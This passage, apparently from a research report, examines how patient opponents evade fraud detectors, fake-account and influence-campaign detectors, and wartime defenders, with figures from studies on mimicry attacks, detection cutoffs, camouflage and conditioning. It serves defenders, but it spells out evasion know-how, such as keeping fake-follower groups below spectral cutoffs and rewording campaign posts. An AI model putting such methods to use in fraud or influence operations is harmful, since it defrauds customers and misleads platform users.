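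But a trained model need not reason as coarsely as the students did. The researchers gave receivers a single average, with no breakdown by round. A flexible model trained on thousands of finished games, with the round number as an input, could learn that lies cluster in round five even among senders with a clean record. It could not learn this from games that all stopped at round four. A deployed aid may have the same limitation if its opponents have not yet used their good records to deceive, or if too few large cases have reliable labels.

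Other features of the experiment make its percentages hard to apply elsewhere. Everyone knew which round mattered most, and receivers immediately found out whether each message was true. Neither is usual in fraud or war. Each human sender also had to tell between nine and eleven lies in 20 rounds, so telling the truth four times at the start only meant sending early some truthful messages that were required anyway. That may have made patience more popular than it would be among opponents who give something up with every honest act. The 28% figure is a poor guide to how many fraudsters are waiting at a particular bank. The experiment does seem likely to generalise in showing that relying on a correct average can lead to a confident mistake at a predictable moment.

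### Whether a waiting opponent leaves traces

*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) studies whether opponents give themselves away while they wait, using a model of a predator approaching its prey through a forest. The forest makes noise at random, and each of the predator's steps also makes a noise. The predator can step while the forest is already noisy, which hides the step completely, or step during a silence and create a noise that would not otherwise have occurred.

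If the forest is naturally noisy 30% of the time, a predator who moves only during that noise takes about 30 steps in 100 periods. The prey hears exactly what it would hear if it were alone, so no statistical test on the noise can detect the predator. Noor and Payró show that this strategy can be part of an equilibrium when the prey starts out unsuspecting.

When the prey is suspicious, the predator has to make some extra noise in equilibrium, though this doesn't necessarily help the prey. Suppose the prey expects a predator to take a step in 90% of the periods that would otherwise be silent. A silence is then only a tenth as likely with a predator present as without one, so a single silence cuts the prey's estimated odds of danger by a factor of ten. The predator can stay still for one silence, let the estimate fall, and move only under cover from then on.

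Extra noise leaves a trace in the class of equilibria that Noor and Payró examine. Some streaks of noise become more likely to continue the longer they last, which never happens with random noise. These results depend on a perfectly patient predator and a prey that considers only the current period, so a defender cannot count on finding such streaks in real records.

An opponent can also be hidden in one set of records but visible in another. Noor and Payró mention the luxury group LVMH, which tried to take over Hermès by buying 4.9% of its shares at a time, because French law required disclosure of holdings above 5%. The attempt failed when Hermès noticed how little of its stock was still trading.

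## What payment fraud shows

Banks and payment companies score huge numbers of transactions for fraud and later learn which ones customers disputed. Researchers can therefore measure how well imitating a normal transaction history hides fraud, although they usually have to simulate the imitators.

### How a payment gets its score

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, describe Banksealer, which ranks payments at an Italian bank so that analysts can check the most suspicious ones. For each customer, it counts how often past payments fell into each range of amounts and times of day, went to each recipient, and so on. A new payment's anomaly score is

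Σ wᵢ log(1 / fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is how often the customer's payments have had this value of feature i, divided by the frequency of that customer's most common value. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. A payment that matches the customer's most common value on every feature scores zero. Banksealer then multiplies the score by the payment amount, so analysts see large, strange payments first.

Suppose a customer has made 40 transfers under €100 and 10 between €100 and €500. For a transfer of €300, f is 10/40, so the amount contributes log 4, or about 1.39, before weighting. If the customer makes 30 more transfers of €300, the two ranges are equally common and the amount contributes nothing.

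Banksealer uses data from other customers when a customer's own record is thin. If a payment contains a value the customer has never used, Banksealer considers how rare that value is across the bank. If the customer has made few payments, it also compares the new payment with the habits of similar customers. A separate check raises an alarm when a customer's total spending or number of payments exceeds that customer's past average by more than one standard deviation.

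Other detectors learn from labelled examples of fraud. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested several that use features such as the customer's average payment amount, the number of payments in the past week or month, and whether the recipient is new.

A long clean history lowers the score in both designs. It makes more amounts and recipients familiar, and a model trained on labels may also learn that old accounts have rarely been fraudulent. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraudulent business deposits, describes newer clients as riskier and sets the cutoff at 18 months, partly because fraudsters often maintain a healthy credit profile for months or years before they default. A fraudster who can guess the cutoff can wait until it has passed before defaulting.

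### Building a history or taking one over

A fraudster who warms an account with small, ordinary payments makes later, larger ones look normal, and the change to fraud can be gradual. *ScamSweeper* (2025), which presents a detector of cryptocurrency scams, traces one reported scam account that first copied typical transactions, then moved gradually to defrauding users over a period nine times as long. A detector that looks for sudden jumps might have missed the change.

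The man with 20 fake identities in FinCEN's report exploited the way his lenders estimated the risk of default. They treated each repayment as evidence that he would repay next time, so they raised his limits. Such repayments cost a fraudster little because he keeps what he bought. Someone who spends and repays $300 a month for 18 months has paid $5,400 for $5,400 worth of goods, so imitating a reliable borrower has cost him only fees and interest, though he has had to wait 18 months.

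A *money mule* is someone whose account passes on stolen money. A criminal who recruits an established customer gets a genuine history that nobody had to stage. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a mule detector in use, gives the example of a customer on record for over 32 years. The detector flagged the customer because activity in the past week was unusually high compared with the past 180 days, and an analyst confirmed it as a mule case. A mule who kept the weekly totals steady would not have triggered this flag.

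### Simulated thieves who copy their victims

A thief who takes over an account has to fit the victim's existing history. Carminati and colleagues tested this in a 2018 study, using transfers by 92,653 customers. They built the fraud detector Banksealer's profiles from seven months of data and added invented frauds to the last month, because the bank knew of no real ones. The bank's analysts could check between 1% and 5% of transactions.

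Banksealer caught the crudest frauds easily. When the thief connected from abroad and sent at least €10,000 to a foreign account, it ranked 98% of the frauds in the top 1% of payments. When malware on the victim's own computer diverted the money to an Italian account, it ranked 45% of them that high.

The researchers then simulated a thief who knew how Banksealer worked and had watched the victim's payments. Software chose the amounts and times that would steal the most money while keeping each payment's predicted risk in the lower half of the ranking and the customer's totals below the alarm threshold. Only 19% of these frauds ranked in the top 1%. When the software could choose any payment with a predicted risk outside the top quarter, 20% of the frauds ranked in the top 1%.

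Analysts who checked the top 5%, or about 3,000 payments, would still have found all of the roughly 100 frauds. The disguise was probably imperfect because the thief could choose the amount and the time but had to send the money to an unfamiliar recipient. These figures cover customers with many past payments. When the researchers included customers with few, only 5% of the more cautious thief's frauds ranked in the top 1%, and analysts would have had to check the top 11% to find them all.

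In the 2020 study, the attacker did not know how the bank's detector worked. The attacker trained a stand-in detector on bank data from about two years earlier, watched each victim's payments for a month, and dropped the 30% to 50% of planned thefts that the stand-in flagged. The table shows what share of ordinary simulated frauds each detector caught, and what share it caught when the attacker prepared this way.

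| Detector | Ordinary simulated frauds | 20 copied payments of €2,500 per victim | 5 copied payments of €15,000 per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 37% | 38% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 20% | 13% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 46% | 16% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 15% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 0% | 2% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 5% | 25% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best of the six on ordinary frauds and still missed more than 60% of the copied ones. Making fewer, larger payments also helped the thief. The random forest detected the attack on 93% of victims when the thief made 20 payments, but on only 68% when the thief made five. This fits the earlier argument for saving a deception until the stakes are higher, since each use is another chance to be caught.

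A simpler explanation for Banksealer's poor result on ordinary frauds is that the researchers kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who tended to distrust only transactions from foreign countries. Two years earlier, the same system had ranked 98% of one type of fraud in the top 1%, so these rates depend heavily on how researchers tune a detector and which frauds they invent.

Real thieves may rarely copy a victim's habits. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that a thief must first see those habits, usually by infecting the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. They also cite earlier evidence that most card thieves seem to ignore the cardholder's past behaviour when they first use a stolen card. Their simulated attacker never sees that history but learns by trial and error which payments a detector accepts, and it was effective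 against two detectors. Thieves may therefore be able to exploit what a detector expects of cardholders in general without studying any one of them.

An attack that works in the laboratory can be much less effective against a live system. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, 2021) reports three methods that succeeded every time on a public credit dataset, but a production fraud detector accepted only 13.6% of the altered frauds. Results are also hard to compare across studies in this field because they use different data, attacks and measures of success (*FraudBench*, 2026).

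### Customers whose histories hide more

Even a careless thief can steal more by choosing a victim whose spending varies widely. Suppose two customers each spend €500 a month on average, with standard deviations of €50 and €300. If the alarm threshold is one standard deviation above the average, a thief can add €50 to the first customer's usual spending without setting off the alarm, and €300 to the second's.

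In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) measured how much such differences are worth, using purchases that customers of an online shop made between 2010 and 2012. They trained a stand-in detector, inserted fake purchases into customers' histories, and recorded how much money it let through. A second model learned to predict that amount from summary statistics such as the average and spread of a customer's purchases. A simulated thief used these predictions to pick 100 accounts, then attacked them with a different detector in place.

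In tests with data on 1,921 customers and the random forest version of the predictor, choosing victims helped the two simpler attacks more than the most evasive one. When the thief picked the details of each purchase at random, 24.3% of the frauds got past the detector on randomly chosen accounts and 38.4% on selected ones. When the thief predicted the amount of the victim's next purchase and copied it, the share rose from 36.0% to 58.2%. The most evasive attack adjusted each purchase until the stand-in detector was slow to flag it. It succeeded 92.8% of the time on random accounts, and choosing victims added about six percentage points.

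The accounts where fraud was best hidden tended to have larger purchases, longer gaps between them and more varied amounts. The link with large purchases arises partly because the researchers scored accounts by the money stolen. But these accounts also had more undetected frauds, not just larger ones. A fraudster warming an account can create such irregular spending on purpose.

The study covers only the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases, out of more than 556,000, so it doesn't show how well fraud can be hidden among customers with short histories, the group Banksealer had the most difficulty with. A defender can use the same analysis to find the accounts where fraud is hardest to detect and require extra authentication on them.

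### Learning from 24.5 million histories

*TRIDENT-Seq*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the payments company Ant International, trains a model on payment histories before introducing any fraud labels. The researchers split each history into the oldest 60% of its payments and the newest 40%. They summarised the newer part in 24 numbers, which describe its amounts, its timing and how often details such as the card or device changed. Given the older part, the model has to pick the matching summary from a set of candidates.

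The candidates come from histories with a similar number, size and timing of payments. Otherwise the model could do well by matching busy customers with busy futures, without learning anything subtler. With random candidates, the model caught 5.6% of fraud after training on a tenth of the fraud labels from a digital wallet business, compared with 24.6% for the original design. This matters for staging because the overall level of activity is probably the easiest part of a history to fake.

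After this first stage, the researchers trained a copy of the model on labelled fraud from each of three businesses. They assumed the company would intervene in only the riskiest 0.5% of payments, because every intervention inconveniences honest customers.

| Business | Average payments in a history | Test payments with no history | Fraud caught without the first stage | Fraud caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
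| Digital wallet | 125.8 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 28.3% |
| Shopping platform | 29.5 | 30.6% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Small merchants | 7.8 | 76.9% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

The first stage helped everywhere, and most where histories were longest. However, a rival model did better on the shopping platform, where it caught 11.4% of fraud. The wallet results are also less certain, because the training data there contained only 732 cases of fraud. The new model still performed well in live use. Between June and October 2026, Ant International randomly divided about 28 million transactions between it and two other models. Chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) were 37.7% lower as a share of the money spent under the new model than under the company's previous type of model.

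The small-merchant data also show that having a history is not in itself a sign that a payment is legitimate. The 23% of payments with a history accounted for 86% of the fraud risk and were about 20 times as likely to be fraudulent as the rest. One possible reason is that a history can include failed attempts from a few minutes earlier.

The case study of 2,880 annotated histories used the model after the first stage, when it had seen no fraud labels but had learned to separate most rapid retries from account warming. The retries are a form of *evasion*, in which someone rapidly changes cards, devices or timing to get past controls. In one history, a fraudster switched cards after one rejection, changed both card and device after a second, and succeeded on the third attempt, 120 seconds after the first. Warming appeared as a slow build-up of routine payments.

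Honest new customers also accumulate routine payments, and the case study did not show that the model can tell their accounts from warmed ones. *Tide* deliberately creates a similar difficulty in its synthetic data by giving some honest accounts rapid flows of money in and out, for example to pay for an emergency. The detection rates in *TRIDENT-Seq* combine all kinds of recorded fraud, so they do not show how often the model catches warmed accounts.

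### Fraud missing from the labels

The detection rates for Ant International's real payments cover only fraud that somebody reported, and some reports arrive late. Of the fraud reports the company had received by late October 2026 for its April and May payments, 66% arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 days and 98% within 120. If the company had trained a model after 30 days, about a third of these frauds would have been labelled "honest".

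Blocking a payment also removes a label, because a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback. In the small-merchant trial, the researchers therefore let all three models score payments for eight weeks without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.8% of those that turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 7.4% for the previous type of model. Such a pause, like a random audit, can recover labels lost to blocking, but it cannot reveal the purpose of an account whose owner is still behaving well.

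Some fraud is never labeled as fraud. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes a card with 66 payments in one day, mostly of 99 cents and about three minutes apart. The financial institution had considered them honest until a new detector flagged them and the institution's staff confirmed the fraud. If a pattern this regular can go unnoticed, a carefully staged account is even more likely to. Invented identities make the problem worse because no real customer can dispute a charge, and the lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

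This makes it hard to say how common such fraud is. The Federal Reserve cites industry estimates of 1% to 3%, which would mean 1,000 to 3,000 synthetic identities at a bank with 100,000 accounts. Suppose the bank has identified 500 of them and its aid flags 400 of those. The aid appears to catch 80%, but if there are really 3,000 and it misses all the others, it catches about 13%. The bank can't tell from its labels which rate is right.

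Counts of mule accounts have the same weakness, since they include only the accounts somebody has identified. A count may rise because there are more mules or because banks are looking harder, and it may fall because mules have become better at appearing ordinary. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this, because the accounts that fraudsters staged well are the most likely to be missing.

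## What content moderation shows

Banks judge a customer mainly by that customer's own record, while social media platforms and review sites also look at how accounts relate to one another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) divides detection into three levels: an account's profile and history, the content of its posts, and signs that many accounts belong to one campaign. At each level, moderators rely on learned expectations. Old accounts with a clean record are usually safer than new ones, genuine people follow a varied mix of accounts, harmful posts attract more reports, and strangers rarely act in unison. An opponent can stage all of these patterns, usually without depositing any money.

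### Aged and hijacked accounts

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts that were mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and left almost unused. Meta believes the operator was storing them until they looked old and legitimate, probably for other people to use in scams. Classifiers trained on behaviour have little data to judge such accounts by, because the accounts do almost nothing. One clue was the names, which a script had apparently generated. Some were unpronounceable strings of Hindi consonants. Copying names from a phone directory would have avoided that mistake, though Meta also used other signals from registration, which it does not describe.

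An opponent who hijacks an account gains its genuine posting history. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) describes an academic who rarely posted on the social network Bluesky, and then mostly about natural resources. A fake news report appeared on his account that blamed a police shortage in France on the country's support for Ukraine. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* quotes Bluesky's safety team as saying that most of the hijacked accounts were older and dormant, and that the hijackers had probably used leaked passwords.

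*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) looks for changes in what an account does, because follower counts and posting rates have become unreliable. The academic's account changed abruptly, but a stored account has no earlier behaviour to compare with, and a patient hijacker could gradually change what an account posts about.

Hijackers on Bluesky may not have gained much from the histories of the accounts they stole. According to Digital Today's *Bluesky blocks 8526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state linked activity* (2026), Bluesky deleted most of these accounts within hours of their first post, after about 50 views on average. Those figures exclude any accounts that Bluesky didn't find.

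### Fake followers

People who want to look popular can buy followers. Jiang, Cui and colleagues, in *CatchSync*, found 3 million Twitter accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group. (A later paper, Ban, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *FraudTrap*, places this case on the Chinese platform Weibo, but the original was on Twitter.)

CatchSync looks at the users an account follows and measures how closely they resemble one another, and users in general, in popularity and influence. Genuine people tend to follow a mix of celebrities and ordinary users, while hired accounts follow customers with similar profiles. The largest group it flagged had 91,035 followers and 667 customers. Jiang and colleagues argue that each account looked only slightly odd by itself, perhaps because of a strange name or few posts, but that the group was clearly suspicious.

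Their own check shows how hard this is to confirm. Volunteers read 1,000 Twitter profiles, 500 of them flagged by CatchSync, and judged only 173 suspicious, so they cleared at least 327 of the flagged accounts. Because the volunteers judged each profile on its own, their labels can't show whether CatchSync flags many honest people or detects fraud that is visible only in the group.

Other detectors of that period used singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of who follows whom into patterns and ranks them by strength. On a large platform, only the strongest few dozen are practical to compute. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014) showed how an opponent could stay below that cutoff. If s fake accounts all follow the same c customers, the strength of the pattern is √(sc). The 50th strongest pattern on Twitter had a strength of 960.1,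 so 960 fake accounts could all follow the same 960 customers without appearing among the top 50.

An operator can also spread the work over a larger pool of f accounts. Each of the c customers still gets s followers, but the strength falls to s√(c/f). Suppose 1,000 customers each want 1,000 followers. A pool of 1,000 accounts produces a strength of 1,000, which is above the cutoff, while a pool of 4,000 produces 500, well below it. Fake reviews can escape detection in the same way. On Amazon, where the average product had 12.5 reviews, 140 accounts could each have reviewed the same 140 products unnoticed.

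Shah and colleagues call attacks above the cutoff blatant and those below it stealthy. Either kind may use *camouflage*, which is links to honest accounts that nobody paid for. Existing methods could catch blatant attacks, sometimes even when they used camouflage, but not stealthy ones. The new detector, fBox, treats an account's absence from the strong patterns as a possible sign of an attack. People who follow celebrities show up in those patterns, while accounts that follow only obscure paying customers barely appear in them. Among accounts with the same number of links, fBox flags the 1% that the strong patterns explain worst.

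fBox flagged about 150,000 Twitter accounts, all of which an older detector, SpokEn, had missed. In a sample of 65,743 accounts, fBox flagged 1,133, and Twitter or Google had caught only 347 of those. Since hand checks found at least 93% of such flags correct, Twitter had probably missed about two thirds of the fraudulent accounts that fBox found. But fBox missed 91% of the 4,025 accounts in the sample that Twitter and Google had caught, so it can supplement other detectors but can't replace them.

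In simulated attacks where half of the fake accounts' links were camouflage, fBox still caught every customer and more than 80% of the fake followers. But the camouflage links went to random honest accounts. Following celebrities would probably have worked better, because it would have put the fake accounts into the strong patterns.

### Four kinds of camouflage

Ban and colleagues list four methods of camouflage. Fake accounts can link to honest accounts at random, or they can link to popular ones. An operator can also hijack honest accounts and use them to make the paid links. In the fourth method, which Ban and colleagues call reverse camouflage, the operator tricks ordinary users into linking to the customer.

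Their detector, FraudTrap, compares the customers instead of the fake accounts. It divides the number of reviewers that two products share by the number who reviewed either. Suppose an operator sells 100 reviews to each of two products, choosing reviewers at random from a pool of fake accounts. (These figures are invented.)

| What the operator does | Shared reviewers | Reviewers of either product | Similarity |
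|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a pool of 200 accounts | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| Also has them review honest products | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| Also draws 300 different genuine reviewers to each product | 50 | 750 | 0.07 |
| Uses a pool of 2,000 accounts and nothing else | 5 | 195 | 0.03 |

Reviewing honest products does not change the similarity, and Ban and colleagues prove this in general. Their proof does not cover reverse camouflage, which cuts the similarity by four fifths here, and by more with a larger pool. Most pairs of honest products share almost no reviewers, so a similarity of 0.03 may still stand out, but by a much smaller margin.

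FraudTrap did very well on fraud that the researchers had added to Amazon data. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fraudulent product above a random honest one (0.5 for guessing), reached 0.999 in one product category. On labelled fake reviews from Yelp, it scored 0.99 on the smallest dataset but only 0.78 on the largest, where CatchSync did about as well. The Yelp tests counted a restaurant as fraudulent only if it had more than 40 fake reviews.

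### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Language models have made it easy to vary what a group of accounts posts. Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, if only for profile photos. OpenAI banned a group of users, probably Russian, who had ChatGPT write comments for five platforms and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports another purge, aimed at automated replies and fake engagement.

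Takedowns show which accounts a platform caught but not how many it missed. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore added synthetic campaigns to real data from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus up to four that pushed an invented story. A language model wrote all of these posts. The table shows how well five detectors ranked the campaign's channels above honest ones.

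| What the detector looks for | AUC when the campaign shows it | How the operator adapts | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | Drops the link | Uninformative |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | Avoids distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
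| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Also posts the story once a day instead of four times | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator loses almost nothing by rewording posts, spacing them out and dropping links. The last detector compares meanings, even across languages, and it found every campaign that posted its story four times a day. For quieter campaigns its AUC was 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The detector still limits the campaigns it misses, because when an operator posts less to avoid it, readers see the story a quarter as often.

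### Whether groups give themselves away

The best argument for looking at groups is that fraudsters have to reuse phone numbers, devices and accounts to make a profit, as Ban and colleagues point out, so their accounts end up with something in common. Meta's report supports this with the example of a gift-card scam with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that appeared to be spread across many countries, although a disproportionate number ran from a few devices. The detectors in the Telegram study had access only to public posts, and a platform that also has device and registration data should do better.

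How long this advantage lasts depends on how much it costs to keep accounts separate. Fake accounts seem plentiful. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that TikTok US removed more than 14 million fake accounts in one quarter and blocked nearly 65 million spam sign-ups. Separate devices cost more, so checking devices is better than checking posting times. But a state with one important message can afford to spend more per account than a seller of cheap followers.

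The evidence also comes from groups that were caught. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage excludes the fake accounts Meta missed. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in that quarter, up from 4% in the previous one.

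### Honest users who look like a campaign

Genuine groups also act together. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, emotional contagion and shared identity can align people's behaviour without a plan. News channels that relay reports from the same agencies resemble one another even more.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how often detectors wrongly flagged honest channels when each detector's threshold was low enough to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. Against campaigns that posted their story four times a day, the detector that looks for similar meanings wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of honest channels. Against a quiet campaign whose channels each told the story in their own style, it wrongly flagged 16.6%. With ten campaign channels among 195 honest ones, that would be 8 correct flags and about 32 false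 ones. With 10,000 honest channels and the same error rate, there would be 1,660 false flags for the same 8 correct ones.

The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector of similar wording, tested during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates mean little, but a moderator who used either detector to ban accounts could accidentally silence one political side more than another.

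People who are persuaded by a campaign are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. In a simulation of Telegram where a language model ran the honest channels as well as the campaign's, up to 15 honest channels began repeating the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged some of them. This resembles reverse camouflage, except that the operator only has to persuade people. No detector worked in that simulation, because the honest channels' posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as in the real data. Having a single model write all the posts exaggerates the problem, but honest people who write with the same few chatbots may also start to look coordinated.

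### Mass reporting

An opponent can cause false alarms by having many accounts report an innocent post. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, and that ten or more users report 60 of the harmful posts and 20 of the harmless ones. A post with ten or more reports is then 75% likely to be harmful. If a group of ten people reports another 180 harmless posts, only 60 of the 260 heavily reported posts are harmful, or 23%. A moderation aid that still assumes 75% is wrong because it treats the group's coordinated reports as ten independent complaints.

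A platform that removes posts automatically after ten reports would now delete 200 harmless posts instead of 20. Raising the threshold would protect some harmless posts but let more harmful ones through. The platform could give more weight to users whose past reports were accurate, but members of the group could earn that status by first reporting real violations. It could also give less weight to reports that arrive together, but a shocking post can lead many unconnected users to report it at once.

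A low number of reports is not good evidence of innocence either. Meta found that people often mistook the gift-card scam's bait posts for ordinary junk and so might never report them. Donors to fake charities often never learn that they were cheated.

Mistaken bans do more harm when nobody reviews them independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. If mass reporting caused a ban, a second model that relied on the same reports would probably uphold it.

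## What the record of military deception shows

Historians of war can read both sides' files afterwards and compare what a commander believed with what the enemy was doing, whereas banks and platforms often never learn which cases fooled them. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, collected data on 232 engagements fought between 1914 and 1973. The CIA research paper *Deception Maxims* (April 1980) used this data to examine old rules of thumb for deceiving an enemy.

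The US Army later adopted ten of these rules. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from the Army's field manual on battlefield deception, supports some of them with figures from the CIA's research and describes others as anecdotal. Nearly all the victims of these deceptions were people, so the figures apply to a decision aid only where a model would go wrong for the same reason they did.

### Deceptions that match what the enemy believes

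Magruder's principle is that it is generally easier to get an enemy to keep a belief than to change it. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, trace the name to John B. Magruder, a Confederate general known for trickery in the Peninsula Campaign of 1862. In 110 of the 131 deceptions in Whaley's data, the deceiver built the plan around something the enemy already believed.

| Deception plan | Cases | Cases in which surprise followed | Share |
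|---|---|---|---|
| Matched what the enemy already believed | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not match it | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Only eight of the 131 deceptions failed to achieve surprise: four of the 110 that matched the enemy's beliefs and four of the 21 that did not. The difference is probably not just luck, since if matching made no difference, at least four of the eight failures would fall among the 21 unmatched cases only about 2% of the time. But deception usually worked even when it went against the enemy's beliefs, so a defender who guards only against deceptions that confirm existing beliefs will miss some.

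It is also hard to tell how much the deception contributed. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers expected the Allies to land near Calais. The Allies knew this from decoded German messages and designed their deception to strengthen the belief. A commander who is already wrong may well stay wrong without any deception, and in the table that would still count as a success for the deceiver.

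The Allies made this mistake themselves. They also pretended to threaten Norway, and when decoded messages showed that German troops were staying there, planners in London concluded that the Germans believed the threat. According to the US Army, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", not because of the deception.

The CIA paper warns that its cases are a convenience sample, chosen because they were available rather than at random, and that they include only operations that ended in battle. An attacker who realised that the enemy had seen through a deception might have called off the attack, and that failure would not appear among the 131 cases. Both success rates are therefore probably too high.

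For a decision aid, the arithmetic in the case of the American fighters that posed as F-105s supports Magruder's principle better than these percentages do.

### Attacks that follow false alarms

Whaley also recorded whether the victim had received false alerts before the real attack. The attack surprised the victim in 92% of the cases with earlier false alerts and in 67% of those without.

The US Army manual describes this as a comparison between deceptions with and without false alerts. That cannot be right if the figures come from the same cases, because 123 of the 131 deceptions (94%) achieved surprise. The group with the 67% rate must include many attacks made without any deception.

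A fairer comparison is between deceptions with and without false alerts. The manual also mentions 23 cases that combined deception with false alerts, all of which achieved surprise. If these are among the 131 deceptions, the other 108 achieved surprise 100 times, or 93%. Even if false alerts made no difference, all 23 cases would achieve surprise by chance about one time in five. So false alerts may help an attacker who is already using deception, but this data can't confirm it.

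The CIA paper also cautions that attackers seldom planned the false alerts. An attacker may, for instance, have postponed an operation several times and accidentally worn out the defender's patience. False alerts have the same effect on an aid that learns from past alarms whether or not they were planned.

Including only battles also causes a problem when these figures are used for prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries experience 300 runs of false alerts, that 25 of these runs end in an attack, and that 23 of the attacks achieve surprise. A collection of battles would contain only the 25 attacks and would show surprise in 92% of them. A warning officer in the middle of a run of false alerts needs to know the chance that an attack is coming at all, which is 25 in 300, or 8%.

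A German operation in the Second World War shows how deliberate conditioning worked. In February 1942 the warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* were at Brest in occupied France and had to get past British radar to escape. Jamming the radar would normally have been a strong sign that something was happening, so General Wolfgang Martini, who led the German air force's signals service, had the radar sites jammed at the same time every day. The operators decided that the atmosphere was disturbing their equipment. On 12 February they dismissed the jamming as more of the same, and the ships got away.

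Suppose, again with invented figures, that interference originally occurred on 1% of ordinary days and would occur on 90% of days with a breakout. A defender who put the chance of a breakout on any given day at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 8% on detecting interference. Once interference occurs every day, it is no longer evidence of a breakout, and the estimate stays at 1 in 1,000. The operators' readings were accurate throughout. They might have used the regular timing of the interference as a clue, although some natural radio interference also varies with the time of day.

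The British used conditioning before their August 1943 raid on Peenemünde, where Germany was developing rockets. For some time they had been sending Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, along the same route to bomb Berlin. Each raid drove people along the route into shelters and drew German fighters to the capital. On the night of 17 August, eight Mosquitoes flew the usual route, and 203 fighters went to Berlin to meet the larger attack they expected. Meanwhile 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde, and 571 of them attacked it.

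The British lost one of the eight Mosquitoes and 40 of the 597 bombers, or 7%. One German account written after the war estimated that the fighters could have shot down another 160 bombers, which would have raised the losses to a third. That number is a guess, but even a much smaller one would have justified the diversion.

At Brest, the Germans taught the British to ignore a warning, while British raids on Berlin led the Germans to respond to one in the wrong place. The daily radar jamming at Brest achieved little by itself, but each Mosquito raid dropped real bombs on Berlin and would have been useful even without the Peenemünde attack. An opponent can keep rehearsing indefinitely if the rehearsals are useful in themselves.

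### Genuine leaks and planted plans

Defenders sometimes obtain what look like the enemy's plans. In the few such cases the CIA paper examined, commanders dismissed four of the five genuine leaks and believed all five of the planted plans.

In one of the genuine cases, early in the war, a German aircraft on its way to Cologne got lost and made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium. The Belgian authorities arrested three officers, who tried to burn the papers they were carrying when the police briefly left them alone. The papers survived and contained top secret plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. According to the US Army's account, the Belgians concluded that the plans were a deception because they believed the Germans could not be so careless with real ones.

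One of the successful plants was a British map from the North African campaign of 1942. Both armies valued British "going maps", which used colours to show how fast vehicles could cross each stretch of desert. The British wanted the Germans to attack a strong defensive position on the Alam el Halfa ridge instead of going around it. They printed a false map that showed bad ground on the way around and easy ground on the direct route, then left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans drove straight to the ridge over rough ground.

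Taken at face value, the ten cases are alarming. If half of all such windfalls were genuine, and commanders believed 20% of the genuine ones and 100% of the plants, only one in six of the documents they believed would be real. All the documents they rejected would be real, so they would do better by reversing every judgement.

Ten cases cannot support that conclusion, especially since they aren't a random sample. People write about planted evidence that worked and about missed warnings, but soon forget forgeries that fooled nobody. The CIA's maxims list drawing conclusions from very small samples as a weakness that deceivers can exploit.

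Still, planted evidence may plausibly look more convincing than a real leak, because someone who forges a plan can arrange for the victim to find it in believable circumstances, whereas real leaks result from odd accidents. According to the US Army manual, successful deceptions often required some effort from the victim, either to obtain the evidence or to work out what it meant. Capturing the armoured car probably made the Germans feel they had won the map for themselves.

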